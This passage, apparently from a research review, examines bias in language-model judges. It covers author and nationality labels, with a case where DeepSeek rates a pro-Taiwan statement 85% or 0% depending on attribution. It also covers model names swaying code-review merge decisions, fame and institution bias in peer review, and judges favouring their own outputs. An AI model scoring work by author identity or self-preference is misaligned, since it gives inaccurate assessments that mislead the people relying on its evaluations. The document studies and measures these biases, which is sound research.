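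Whether this changes the ranking depends on how close the texts' scores are, and model judges tend to score texts very closely. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate the two responses in each pair separately, in whole numbers from 1 to 10. Depending on the judge, between 23% and 48% of the pairs tied, even though another model, GPT-4, had preferred one response in each pair. When scores are this close, a small but consistent bonus for a name can often decide which text ranks higher. Popov's judges scored to one decimal place, which should produce fewer exact ties but would still leave many texts within a tenth or two of each other.

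The average effect is a poor guide to whether a filename will change a single document's result against a fixed pass mark. A shift of 0.12 points will rarely change the result, but a document-specific shift of half a point or more easily could. The marks are also a rough measure of quality. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales across six benchmarks and found that model judges agreed with human raters least on the 0–10 scale and most on the 0–5 scale.

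### Filenames in the prompt and uploaded files

Study 2 resolves the objection that Study 1 had too few documents, but only for texts written by models. Those models came from the same three families as the judges, the topics were deliberately harmless, and only three names represented human authors. Nobody yet has comparable data on 90 documents written by people, so it remains uncertain whether judges prefer human names to AI names when a person wrote the text.

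Popov put the filename inside the prompt, as text next to the document. Uploading the documents as files instead produced different results, so the estimates apply most directly to automated pipelines that paste a filename and a document into one prompt. A teacher who uploads a folder of essays to a chatbot may see other effects, or none.

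## Labels that name a lab, a country or an institution

The judges in Popov's study did not penalize the filename that carried the name Chen, but they were scoring writing quality on topics chosen to be harmless. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Germani and Spitale stated the author's nationality directly and used topics where a judge might expect it to matter, such as Taiwan's sovereignty and vaccination mandates.

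The judges were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek Reasoner from China and a model from the French company Mistral. Each first wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, in answer to a prompt asking for the right position to hold. All four then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0 to 1 (given here as percentages) and added a short explanation. They rated every statement once with no source and once under each of nine labels, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The labels were "a person"; a person from China, France or the US; an unnamed language model; and each of the four models by name and country.

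When the judges saw no source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the idea that models from different countries hold opposing ideologies. The evidence is fairly weak, because the judges were rating positions that similar models had offered as right. One exception to the high agreement was Taiwan, where DeepSeek's blind agreement averaged 92% with its own statements and 56% with Grok 2's.

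Because the ratings start high, label penalties will show up in the averages more readily than bonuses. A label can lower a rating of 95% by a lot but can raise it by only 5 points.

### "A person from China"

All four judges agreed less with the same statements when a label attributed them to a person from China. DeepSeek's agreement fell the most, to 6.18 percentage points below its blind average. For a judge that starts near 95% agreement, a fall of that size more than doubles its disagreement.

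The effect was much larger on international politics, where agreement fell by 24.43 points for DeepSeek, 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral and 2.64 for o3-mini. The drop for Mistral was not statistically significant, but the smaller drop for o3-mini was. This may be because the study's usual test compares the ranks of the ratings, not their averages. If the ratings of a few statements fall almost to zero and the rest barely move, the average drops but most of the ranks stay the same.

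International politics made up three of the 24 topics: Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on Gaza. Since each topic had the same number of statements, the fall on Taiwan must have been about 51 points for the three to average 24.43. Taiwan and Ukraine together then account for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop:

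(51.3 + 23.2) / 24 ≈ 3.1 of the 6.18 points.

The other results were also uneven. DeepSeek penalised the Chinese label on media freedom but not significantly on social media regulation or health misinformation, and the label had no visible effect on environmental topics. Because the effect depends so much on the topic, the overall average mostly reflects which 24 topics the researchers chose. Having 192,000 ratings doesn't reduce this problem much, because one model's 50 answers to the same prompt are likely to resemble each other.

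### One Taiwan statement, rated 85% and 0%

Grok 2 wrote a statement calling for Taiwan to be recognized as a sovereign state, citing democratic values and self-determination. When the statement was attributed to "a person", DeepSeek gave it 85%. Its explanation focused on the argument's coherence, with the reservation that the statement overlooked the complexities of the One-China policy.

When the label was "a person from China", DeepSeek gave the same statement 0%. Its explanation was now that the statement conflicted with the One-China Principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The reasoning it generated before its answer was that a Chinese person should hold to this principle and therefore should not support Taiwanese independence.

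The example is more extreme than the typical case, since 85% was well above DeepSeek's blind average for Grok 2's statements on Taiwan. Each statement also received only one rating per label, so any single pair of ratings includes some noise. But ratings on the topic fell by about 51 points on average, so noise does not explain the direction of the change.

### Bias or an inference about the speaker?

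Germani and Spitale argue that a model expects a person to share their government's views, and then rates the statement from that point of view. They don't think the models are hostile to Chinese people.

Some of the results fit this explanation well. Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare when the author was given as "a person", and 0% when the author was given as "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more under the Chinese label than with no label, and slightly less under the American one. A general dislike of Chinese authors would not produce that pattern.

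Even so, the inference doesn't justify the rating. A reader told that the author is Chinese might reasonably doubt the label or think the author's view is unusual, but the case for Taiwan's sovereignty is no weaker. If anything, a reader has slightly more reason to listen to someone who argues against their own government's position, perhaps at some risk. DeepSeek seems to have rated how typical the statement was of a Chinese person instead of how strong its argument was. "Bias" is therefore a fair word for the result, although the paper's term, "anti-Chinese bias", suggests an attitude that the data don't establish.

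A better test would include statements that support the Chinese government's position. If a judge's scores follow the views associated with the author, the Chinese label should raise its agreement with a statement that Taiwan belongs to China, whereas a bias against Chinese authors should lower it. The study had no set of such statements because the models wrote only what they judged to be right. Germani and Spitale also suggest that developers' later training may reward models for repeating official positions on sensitive subjects. Their experiment can't separate that effect from associations learned from ordinary text.

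In the press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias*, Germani says that the less favourable judgments appeared even when an argument was logical and well written. But the prompt asked the judges to rate their agreement with a text, and a teacher can disagree with an essay and still give it top marks. The results apply most directly to uses where the model's endorsement matters, such as judging whether a post is misleading, and are much weaker evidence about essay grading. Popov's finding of no penalty for "Chen" is consistent with this, although Popov also used newer judges and a less direct label.

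### When the label named a model

Three of the four judges agreed less with statements when the label named their own model as the source, whether or not the label was true. The fourth, o3-mini, agreed slightly more. Experiments that told judges directly that a text was their own have found the opposite, and the wording may be part of the reason. Germani and Spitale's prompt gave a name and a country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", and never used the word "you". A judge therefore had to recognise its own name, and a Chinese model's own label was also a Chinese label. In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a pro-independence statement was 50% with no source and 0% under its own label, again because of the One-China policy.

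Part of the drop may also be unrelated to self-recognition. Calling the author "an LLM" lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2, and the label "a person" lowered it slightly for the same three judges. For o3-mini, these two labels raised agreement by 0.60 and 0.67 points. This looks like a response to having any label at all, which a placebo is meant to detect. It also makes the study's finding that models trust people more than machines rather fragile, because the two labels' effects differed by well under a point.

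The topic also mattered here. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement averaged 98.3% when the label named Mistral and about 95% when it named any of the other models.

### Identical code under different names

The code-review experiment of September 2026 is a useful comparison because, unlike opinions about Taiwan, judgments about whether code contains a bug can be marked right or wrong. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reviewed 63 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in each pair were identical except for a bug planted in one of them. The reviewer had to answer MERGE or TEST. Testing took three minutes and merging a bug lost two hours, so merging without testing made sense only if the chance of a bug was below one in 40.

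The outcome was the merge probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the experimenter read off the probabilities of the two permitted answers and calculated

P(merge) = p(MERGE) / (p(MERGE) + p(TEST)).

If a reviewer gives MERGE a probability of 0.2 and TEST 0.6, the merge probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. The experimenter averaged this figure over the clean and buggy versions. It has no sampling noise, and it can show a name's influence even when the reviewer's answer stays the same.

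The experimenter used three invented names as placebos. The experimenter also checked which real names each reviewer knew, by asking whether it recognised the model and then asking it ten times who had developed it. Without this check, a weak reaction to a name could mean either that the reviewer had a low opinion of the model or that it did not know the model. As a final check, the experimenter asked the reviewers who had submitted the code, and they answered correctly 99.8% of the time.

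With English instructions, the label "Claude Opus 4.6" raised Qwen's merge probability by 0.19, from about 0.13 to 0.31. Invented names raised it by 0.08, which leaves about 0.11 for Claude's name. According to the experimenter, none of the reviewers could recognize any model names from 2025 or 2026, so Qwen can't have been relying on that model's record and was probably responding to the word "Claude". Qwen ranked its own family last, and even the lowest-scoring Claude label, for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored higher than every Qwen name and all three invented ones.

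With gpt-oss, every family of names lowered the merge probability. OpenAI model names lowered it least and Google's Gemma model names most, changing 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing.

Whether such a shift does any harm depends on its direction, and in this setting misplaced trust wasted more time than misplaced suspicion. Suppose Claude's name raised Qwen's merge probability by 0.19 for clean and buggy code alike. That would add about 22 minutes to the expected time lost on each buggy snippet and save about half a minute on each clean one. The extra suspicion of Gemma's names would waste less time. Even if all 34 changed decisions concerned clean code, the tests would take 102 minutes, which is less than the time lost by merging a single bug. A developer whose code is always delayed may still consider suspicion the worse error.

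Using a submitter's reputation is also more defensible here than in the Taiwan case. If one model writes more bugs than another, its name is evidence about code that the reviewer can't fully check. But the reviewers' opinions of the models would then have to be roughly accurate, and accurate opinions should resemble each other, which these didn't. The experimenter compared the reviewers' rankings of the names using Spearman's correlation, which is +1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Among the reported comparisons, the only correlations clearly different from zero were negative. Chance doesn't explain the disagreement well, because each reviewer's ranking was fairly stable when the experimenter recalculated it on separate halves of the data. Some comparisons used only seven names, so the negative correlations may not mean much, but the results show no sign of the shared preference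 for Claude's name that appeared in the blog-post experiment.

### The effect of the prompt's language

The experimenter then translated the instructions into Polish and Chinese, leaving the code and the line with the name unchanged. The table shows the results for Qwen, with changes in percentage points. The last column is the average merge probability for American names minus the average for Chinese names.

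| Instructions | Merge probability, no name | Change with an invented name | Change with "Claude Opus 4.6" | American minus Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.5% | +7.7 | +18.9 | +2.7 |
| Polish | 28% | −2.1 | +3.1 | −1.2 |
| Chinese | 42.5% | −3.1 | +8.0 | −3.9 |

Qwen's response to Claude's name is more consistent across languages after subtracting the effect of an invented name. The remaining advantage is 11.2 points in English, 5.2 in Polish and 11.1 in Chinese. The change of sign between languages therefore came mainly from Qwen's response to seeing any name at all.

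The reviewers showed no consistent favouritism towards their home countries. With English instructions, Qwen leaned towards American names, Gemma leaned slightly towards Chinese ones (a difference no larger than those among the invented names themselves) and gpt-oss showed no clear preference. With Chinese instructions, however, Qwen favoured Chinese names by 3.9 points. The experimenter's conclusion that no reviewer favoured its own country is therefore right only for the English instructions.

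These results come from a small project that one person completed in less than 17 hours of work, with code written by a single model. The reviewers also had reasoning turned off, so they had to answer without working through the code first. This probably gave the names more influence than they would have on a reviewer that could look for the bug.

### Universities and famous economists

In scientific reviewing, labels of this kind already reach model judges in large numbers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that the AI conference AAAI-26 added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. They list favouritism based on institution, seniority or fame among the worries about AI review systems.

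*Justice in Judgment* (2025) tested language models as reviewers, changing one attribute of a paper's author at a time, and found that nine models systematically favoured highly ranked institutions. The study distinguishes a hard rating, which is the model's most probable rating, from a soft rating, which is based on the probabilities of all possible ratings. If a better-known university raises the probability of a 7 from 30% to 45% while a 6 remains the most likely rating, the hard rating stays at 6 and only the soft rating can reflect the change.

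Famous names have a similar effect, though not on every model. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) had models rate economics papers by the standard of the field's top five journals. Compared with a blind submission, the names of top male economists raised the rating by 0.39 points for GPT, 0.40 for Gemma and 0.23 for LLaMA. For Claude the change was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The names of randomly chosen male authors, which serve as a placebo, added 0.09 points for GPT and almost nothing for the other models, so most of the increase came from fame rather than the presence of a name. For GPT, Gemma and LLaMA, the names of top female economists raised ratings slightly less than those of top men.

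How much of this is a mistake depends on what the rating is for. If it is meant to predict where a paper will be published, telling the model that the author is famous may well make it more accurate, especially if human referees are as impressed by famous names as those who reviewed Vernon Smith's paper. But the author's name shouldn't affect a rating of the paper's quality.

Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, varied the author's apparent standing in more detail. They had models score scientific abstracts from five fields, first alone and then with an invented CV of an authoritative researcher, an invented CV of a less authoritative one, or the names of famous authors. They found systematic authorship bias when the models had this information. Comparing the two CVs controls for the length that a CV adds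 to the prompt.

### Which assistant a lab's models recommend

Labs' names also matter when there is no text to judge. For *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models in autumn 2026 to name and to recommend brands in 42 categories. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other labs' models. Parikh reports that models generally favour their own lab's assistant but not its other products. Google's models, for example, recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other labs' models did.

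This is not strictly a label effect, because nothing is held constant while a name changes. A model that has learned to introduce itself as Claude may simply be most likely to produce that name when someone mentions AI assistants. The 92% does not show that Anthropic's models inflate scores for text labeled as Claude's. In Popov's second study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no detectable preference of that kind.

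Parikh's other results are more helpful on where a model's opinion of a name comes from, a question that Saraf and colleagues raised but didn't test. Models tend to name the market leader but recommend another brand. For running shoes, for instance, they name Nike and recommend Brooks. Parikh tracked this difference through the training of three open models. The association between the recommended brand and advice already existed after the initial training on large amounts of text. It grew stronger at a later stage, when the models learned from pairs of answers which one was better. That stage raised the recommended brand's share over the market leader by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

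Yet Parikh searched 260,000 of the pairs and found only three preferred answers that recommended one of the brands in question. Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the models that decided which answers were better. There is some support for this in one of the three open models, whose choices moved 8 points towards the brands that its judge, GPT-4o, recommends. If opinions about AI labs spread in the same way, a judge could acquire a preference for a lab's name that hardly appears in its own training data, but nobody has tested this.

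## Text labelled as the judge's own or as another model's

Chae and colleagues labelled texts only as the judge's own or as another language model's, so a model's reputation could not affect the scores. The ten models that both wrote and judged the texts included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and openly downloadable models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Lists of story elements instead of prose

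Each model received the same 200 one-sentence story constraints, about events, characters, settings or style, and picked 20 as the most useful for writing a single story. The judges scored these lists of 20, and no stories were written from them. Because every model chose from the same sentences, a list contains none of its author's own wording.

The choices were still distinctive. Each model did the task 30 times, for a total of 300 lists. For each list, Chae and colleagues found the five others that resembled it most and used them to guess which model had written it. They were right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A blind test of whether judges prefer their own lists would have been pointless if the models' lists had been indistinguishable. Accuracy varied widely by model. The method identified all 30 lists by GPT-5.5 and all 30 by Llama 4 Maverick, but only three of the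 30 by Mistral Large 3.

The judges scored each list from 1 to 7 on four criteria: originality, coherence (whether the elements fit into one story), dimensionality (whether they depend on each other for their meaning) and tellability (whether the story would have a point worth telling).

### Blind scores and the mixed-effects model

In the first experiment, every judge scored all 300 lists three times without labels. Seven of the ten judges gave their own lists higher average scores than other models' lists. The gap was +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and +0.86 for GPT-5.5, but −0.67 for Grok 4.3 and −0.90 for the smaller of two Qwen models. Kimi's and GPT-5.5's lists also scored well with most other judges, so much of the gap for these two models probably reflects good choices.

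To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates one overall effect while adjusting for differences between groups. In words, it is

score = average + self effect + judge + selector + list + noise

The experiment was designed to estimate the self effect, which applies only when a judge scores its own list. The judge term accounts for some judges being stricter than others, and the selector term accounts for some models picking better lists. The list term is needed because the 30 scores for one list tend to be high or low together, and treating them as independent would make the result look too certain. The statistical model is "mixed" because it combines a fixed number, the self effect, with adjustments that are assumed to vary randomly around zero.

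Suppose the average score is 4.5, a judge gives scores 0.5 points above average, and a model's lists score 0.6 points above average. The expected score from that judge for that model's lists is then 5.6. If the lists are the judge's own and it gives them 5.8, the extra 0.2 counts towards the self effect.

With all ten judges, the self effect was +0.181 points. Chae and colleagues then dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time on each criterion. The self effect fell to +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.06.

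The paper attributes this result partly to the controls for quality and severity, but with ten judges the average gap is 0.18 with or without those controls. When every judge scores every model's lists, the raw gaps are too high for good selectors and too low for poor ones, and these errors cancel out in the average. The self effect disappeared only when the two judges were excluded.

Judges that give nearly every list the same score can create a self effect even when no model favours itself. For example, Model A might pick good lists, which a fair judge scores 5, and Model B poor ones, which a fair judge scores 4. If both models judge fairly, the gap between a model's score for its own lists and its score for the other's is +1 for A and −1 for B, which averages to zero. If B instead gives every list a 5, its gap is 0 and the average rises to +0.5. Something similar seems to have happened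 here, since the reported averages imply that the other eight judges scored Llama's and Mistral's lists about one point below their own lists, while Llama and Mistral scored their own lists about the same as other models' lists.

Dropping the two judges is therefore reasonable, but the result depends heavily on it. As a check, Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the self effect differ between them. The average was again +0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.44. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence of self-preference on average, but a modest amount remains possible. The self effect also varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so an average near zero could include some judges that favour their own lists and others that mark them down. The blind result fits with other research that attributes most measured self-preference to judges'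 uncertainty about hard questions.

### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of lists for each judge. Each pair had one list by the judge and one by another model, and the judge's blind scores for the two were within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each criterion. The judge then scored every list on its own, three times under each label. Half the labels were false. These are the average scores:

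| | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge really picked it | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model really picked it | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label effect was 0.43 points. It was larger for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53) than for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29). The source effect was 0.02 points, which confirms that the matching worked, since the pairs were chosen to make this effect small. It therefore adds nothing to the blind experiment's evidence on self-preference.

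The interaction was also close to zero, so false labels moved scores about as much as true ones. Either the judges did not compare the label with the list, or they could not tell whose list it was. The judges ran at a high reasoning setting if they had one, so the effect isn't limited to quick answers.

An effect of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale. In Popov's second study, the name of the judge's own model family added at most 0.16 points out of 10, and most of the judges in Germani and Spitale's experiment agreed less with statements labelled with their own names. The wording of the labels may explain part of the difference between these results, but the tasks also differ, and judging a list of story ideas depends more on taste than judging a finished text does.

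All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. The next table compares each judge's labelled scores with its blind ones.

| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
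| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six judges raised their scores for lists labelled as their own and lowered them for lists labelled as another model's. Claude and DeepSeek only raised scores under the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label, and Llama lowered them under both. DeepSeek's +0.10 and the two changes of −0.02 could be due to chance. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "other" label took off 0.28, so the "other" label accounted for about two thirds of the label effect.

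That split is less certain than the total, because the experiment had no placebo label. The published example of a labelled prompt also includes a claim, absent from the blind prompt, that the author picked these elements as the most useful for a story. If that extra wording made judges stricter in general, it would have lowered the figures in both columns without changing the difference between them.

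### Research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals by the same ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, first rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 points, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206. It lowered feasibility by 0.116 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. As a share of the scale, the effect on the overall score was about a third of the effect for story lists.

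The lower feasibility scores suggest that a judge doesn't simply add points to anything it is told is its own. Perhaps proposals that seem more novel to the judges also seem harder to carry out, but the paper doesn't test this.

Both tasks were in English and had no right answers. Chae and colleagues did not compare their story criteria with human ratings, so the results show that labels change the scores but not which label brings them closer to a reader's opinion.

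### Changing the identity of the judge

Whether a text is the judge's own depends on who wrote it and who the judge is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) varied the judge's identity in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. Their paper, from September 2025 and since expanded, reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries.

The idea came from a failed replication. On ChatGPT's public website, the researchers gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and asked it to write "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. It made the choice that favored GPT 98% of the time. When they sent the same task through OpenAI's API, it did so 53% of the time, which is about chance. Unlike the API, the website adds a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, that identifies the model as ChatGPT.

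Adding one line saying so raised the figure to 94%. When GPT-4o was instead told that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%, meaning it assigned nearly every good word to Gemini. When told that it was Kingo, an invented name, it favoured Kingo. The line "You are not ChatGPT" also contains the name but didn't produce the same preference for GPT, so mentioning a name can't by itself explain the result.

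Word lists are a long way from judging, so Lehr and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash give advice on three invented business decisions. The models rated, on 7-point scales, a job applicant who praised one AI model and dismissed another, a security product built on one of the models, and the safety of a hospital chatbot. These are GPT-4o's ratings of the two products:

| Product | GPT-4o told it was ChatGPT | GPT-4o told it was Gemini |
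|---|---|---|
| Hospital chatbot running on GPT | 4.77 | 4.57 |
| Hospital chatbot running on Gemini | 4.61 | 5.12 |
| Security software running on GPT | 5.74 | 5.60 |
| Security software running on Gemini | 5.62 | 5.88 |

GPT-4o scored the GPT chatbot 0.15 points above the Gemini chatbot when assigned its true identity and 0.55 points below it when assigned Gemini's. The two gaps average 0.20 points in favour of the Gemini chatbot, which is GPT-4o's preference with identity balanced out. Each assigned identity moved the gap 0.35 points from that average, towards the chatbot that shared the identity.

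The assigned identity had a smaller effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under its true identity, it rated the GPT chatbot about as safe as the Gemini one (3.90 and 3.84). Under ChatGPT's identity, it rated the GPT chatbot 0.33 points higher than the Gemini one. Across both models and all three decisions, the option that matched the assigned identity received significantly higher ratings in 20 of 24 comparisons.

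A model told it is Gemini may only be playing a part when it prefers the matching option. Lehr and colleagues argue that the preference should then weaken sharply if the system prompt also asks for neutral and unbiased answers. In the ratings, it hardly did. The chance that a random rating of the matching option would beat one of the other option was 65.6% across all the decision experiments, and 64.9% in those repeated with the instruction. This isn't a strong test, because a model can play a part and also be bad at following an instruction to be neutral. Whatever the explanation, one line about the model's identity in the system prompt changed its ratings, and that matters more to someone who uses the model as a judge.

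"Extreme" fairly describes the word choices but fits the ratings less well, since most gaps were under a quarter of a point. The standardised effects look enormous because each model's ratings barely varied. Each comparison repeated a single scenario 240 times per condition, so the results may not extend to other hospitals or products. Both models are now several generations old.

### When a model revises its own draft

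Labels that present a text as the judge's own arise most naturally in self-refinement, the loop of criticism and revision that *Self-Refine* (2023) introduced. A developer may call the text "your draft" in the prompt, or leave it in the conversation as the model's previous message, which also implies that the model wrote it.

An early study found that a model in this kind of loop can increasingly overrate its own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models revise their own translations from Yoruba into English for ten rounds. On a scale with a range of 25 points, GPT-4 scored its first drafts 8.1 points higher than a human rater did. After ten rounds the gap was 14.6 points, although the rater found no measurable improvement in the translations.

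Xu and colleagues never presented the same translation as someone else's work, so this is not a label effect. Some of it may also come from their procedure rather than from self-preference. They kept a revision only when the model scored it higher than the previous version, which favoured revisions that got high scores by chance. Even a fair but inconsistent judge would therefore come to overrate its drafts.

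Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, varied who an answer was attributed to, using questions with right answers. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model, and could change its answer. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. When the prompt credited the visible answer to another model, the rate was 33.2%, so seeing the answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when it was presented as Gemma's own.

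Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence when the advice was blank and gave it no new information. Some preference for a first answer is sensible, since the answer may rest on a good reason, but this preference may also lead a model to leave mistakes in its own draft that it would correct in someone else's.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply. The study defines a model's "blind spot" as the relative drop in its success rate when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without step-by-step reasoning was 64.5%.

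Much of this may have little to do with authorship. A model continues the same reply after an error in its own reply, but starts a new one after an error in the user's message. The design can't separate the effect of this difference from that of authorship, so Tsui limits the claim to a text's role in the conversation. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, which suggests that the models could spot the errors but tended to continue without correcting them.

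The position of a draft in the conversation may matter more than an explicit label. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that stating who wrote a piece of code typically moved a model's ratings by less than half a point out of 10, while presenting the code as the model's own earlier message moved them much more. Half a point is not far below the effect that Chae and colleagues found, so the two studies' results on explicit labels differ less than their conclusions suggest. But a developer who deletes "your" from the prompt and leaves the draft in the model's own message may have removed only the weaker cue.

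## Self-preference with model names hidden and revealed

Hiding model names removes very little of a judge's preference for its own work. The most direct evidence comes from a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models answered 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to an online platform. The models were two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then acted as a judge and ranked all eight answers to every question, including its own, from best to worst without seeing any model names. For a random 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the same answers with each one labelled with the name of the model that wrote it.

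The main measure is Answer Rank Bias, which keeps the answer fixed and compares judges:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means that a judge ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. If seven other judges rank an answer 4th on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd, the bias is +2 positions. A model doesn't get a positive value just for writing well, because the other judges' rankings also reflect the answer's quality.

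On the 200 questions, the average bias was +1.240 positions with names hidden. Revealing the names reduced it by 0.094 positions (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148), or about 8%.

| Judge | Names hidden | Names shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.98 | +2.90 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.26 | +2.17 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.23 | +1.11 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.98 | +0.88 | −0.11 |
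| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.78 | +0.54 | −0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.76 | +0.78 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.71 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.22 | +0.16 | −0.06 |

Only the fall for Claude Opus 5 was significant on its own after correction for testing eight judges. The differences between judges were far larger than any effect of the names. These differences matter in practice because OpenAI's models, which showed the largest bias here, are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking.

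The preference didn't depend on the marking criteria. When the judges ranked 100 of the questions without criteria, the average was +1.26. It was about half as large, between +0.53 and +0.62, when they ranked whole consultations with a simulated patient. Popov also found self-preference without labels in two of three other judges from 2026.

Rankings also reveal a self-preference that scores can miss. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of their rivals, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did. Its scores were probably lower because it graded strictly in general.

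Answer Rank Bias can't detect a name's effect if it is the same for every judge. Suppose the name "Claude" lifts Claude's answer by one position with all eight judges. The rank Claude gives its own answer and the average rank from the other judges then improve equally, so the bias stays the same. The measure would therefore miss a shared liking for Claude's name, such as Saraf and colleagues found in 2025. The small fall in bias might mean that the names made the judges agree more. The experiment shows that names hardly change how much judges favour themselves, but names could still change the rankings.

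### Self-recognition and familiarity as causes

In 2024, researchers proposed two explanations for why language model judges favour their own text even when it is unlabelled. One, suggested by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, is that the judges recognise it. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy.

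Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both were more than 90% accurate, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers call this initial evidence for a causal link but say the correlation can't prove it. A model might, for example, use wordiness as a sign of its own writing and also prefer wordy summaries.

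In a further test, the two summaries in each pair were labelled with their sources, sometimes the wrong way round. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labelled with its own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set. Because this preference depends on the labels, it doesn't show whether a judge recognises its own text without them.

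The summaries had no human quality ratings, but the judges' preferences still give some evidence of bias. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's in 70% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 60% of the same pairs. If the judges agreed on every pair, these figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 130%, so in some pairs each judge must have preferred its own summary, and they can't both be right. The actual totals were also above 100%.

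The second explanation is familiarity. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured it as low perplexity. Perplexity summarises how well a language model predicts a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), using the probability p that it gave to each token in turn:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model, as its own text usually is.

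Wataoka and colleagues used conversations in which people had already chosen between two models' responses. Most of the judges whose perplexity they could measure favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity, most also treated their own responses and other models' about the same, which suggests that a judge doesn't need to recognise its own work to favour it.

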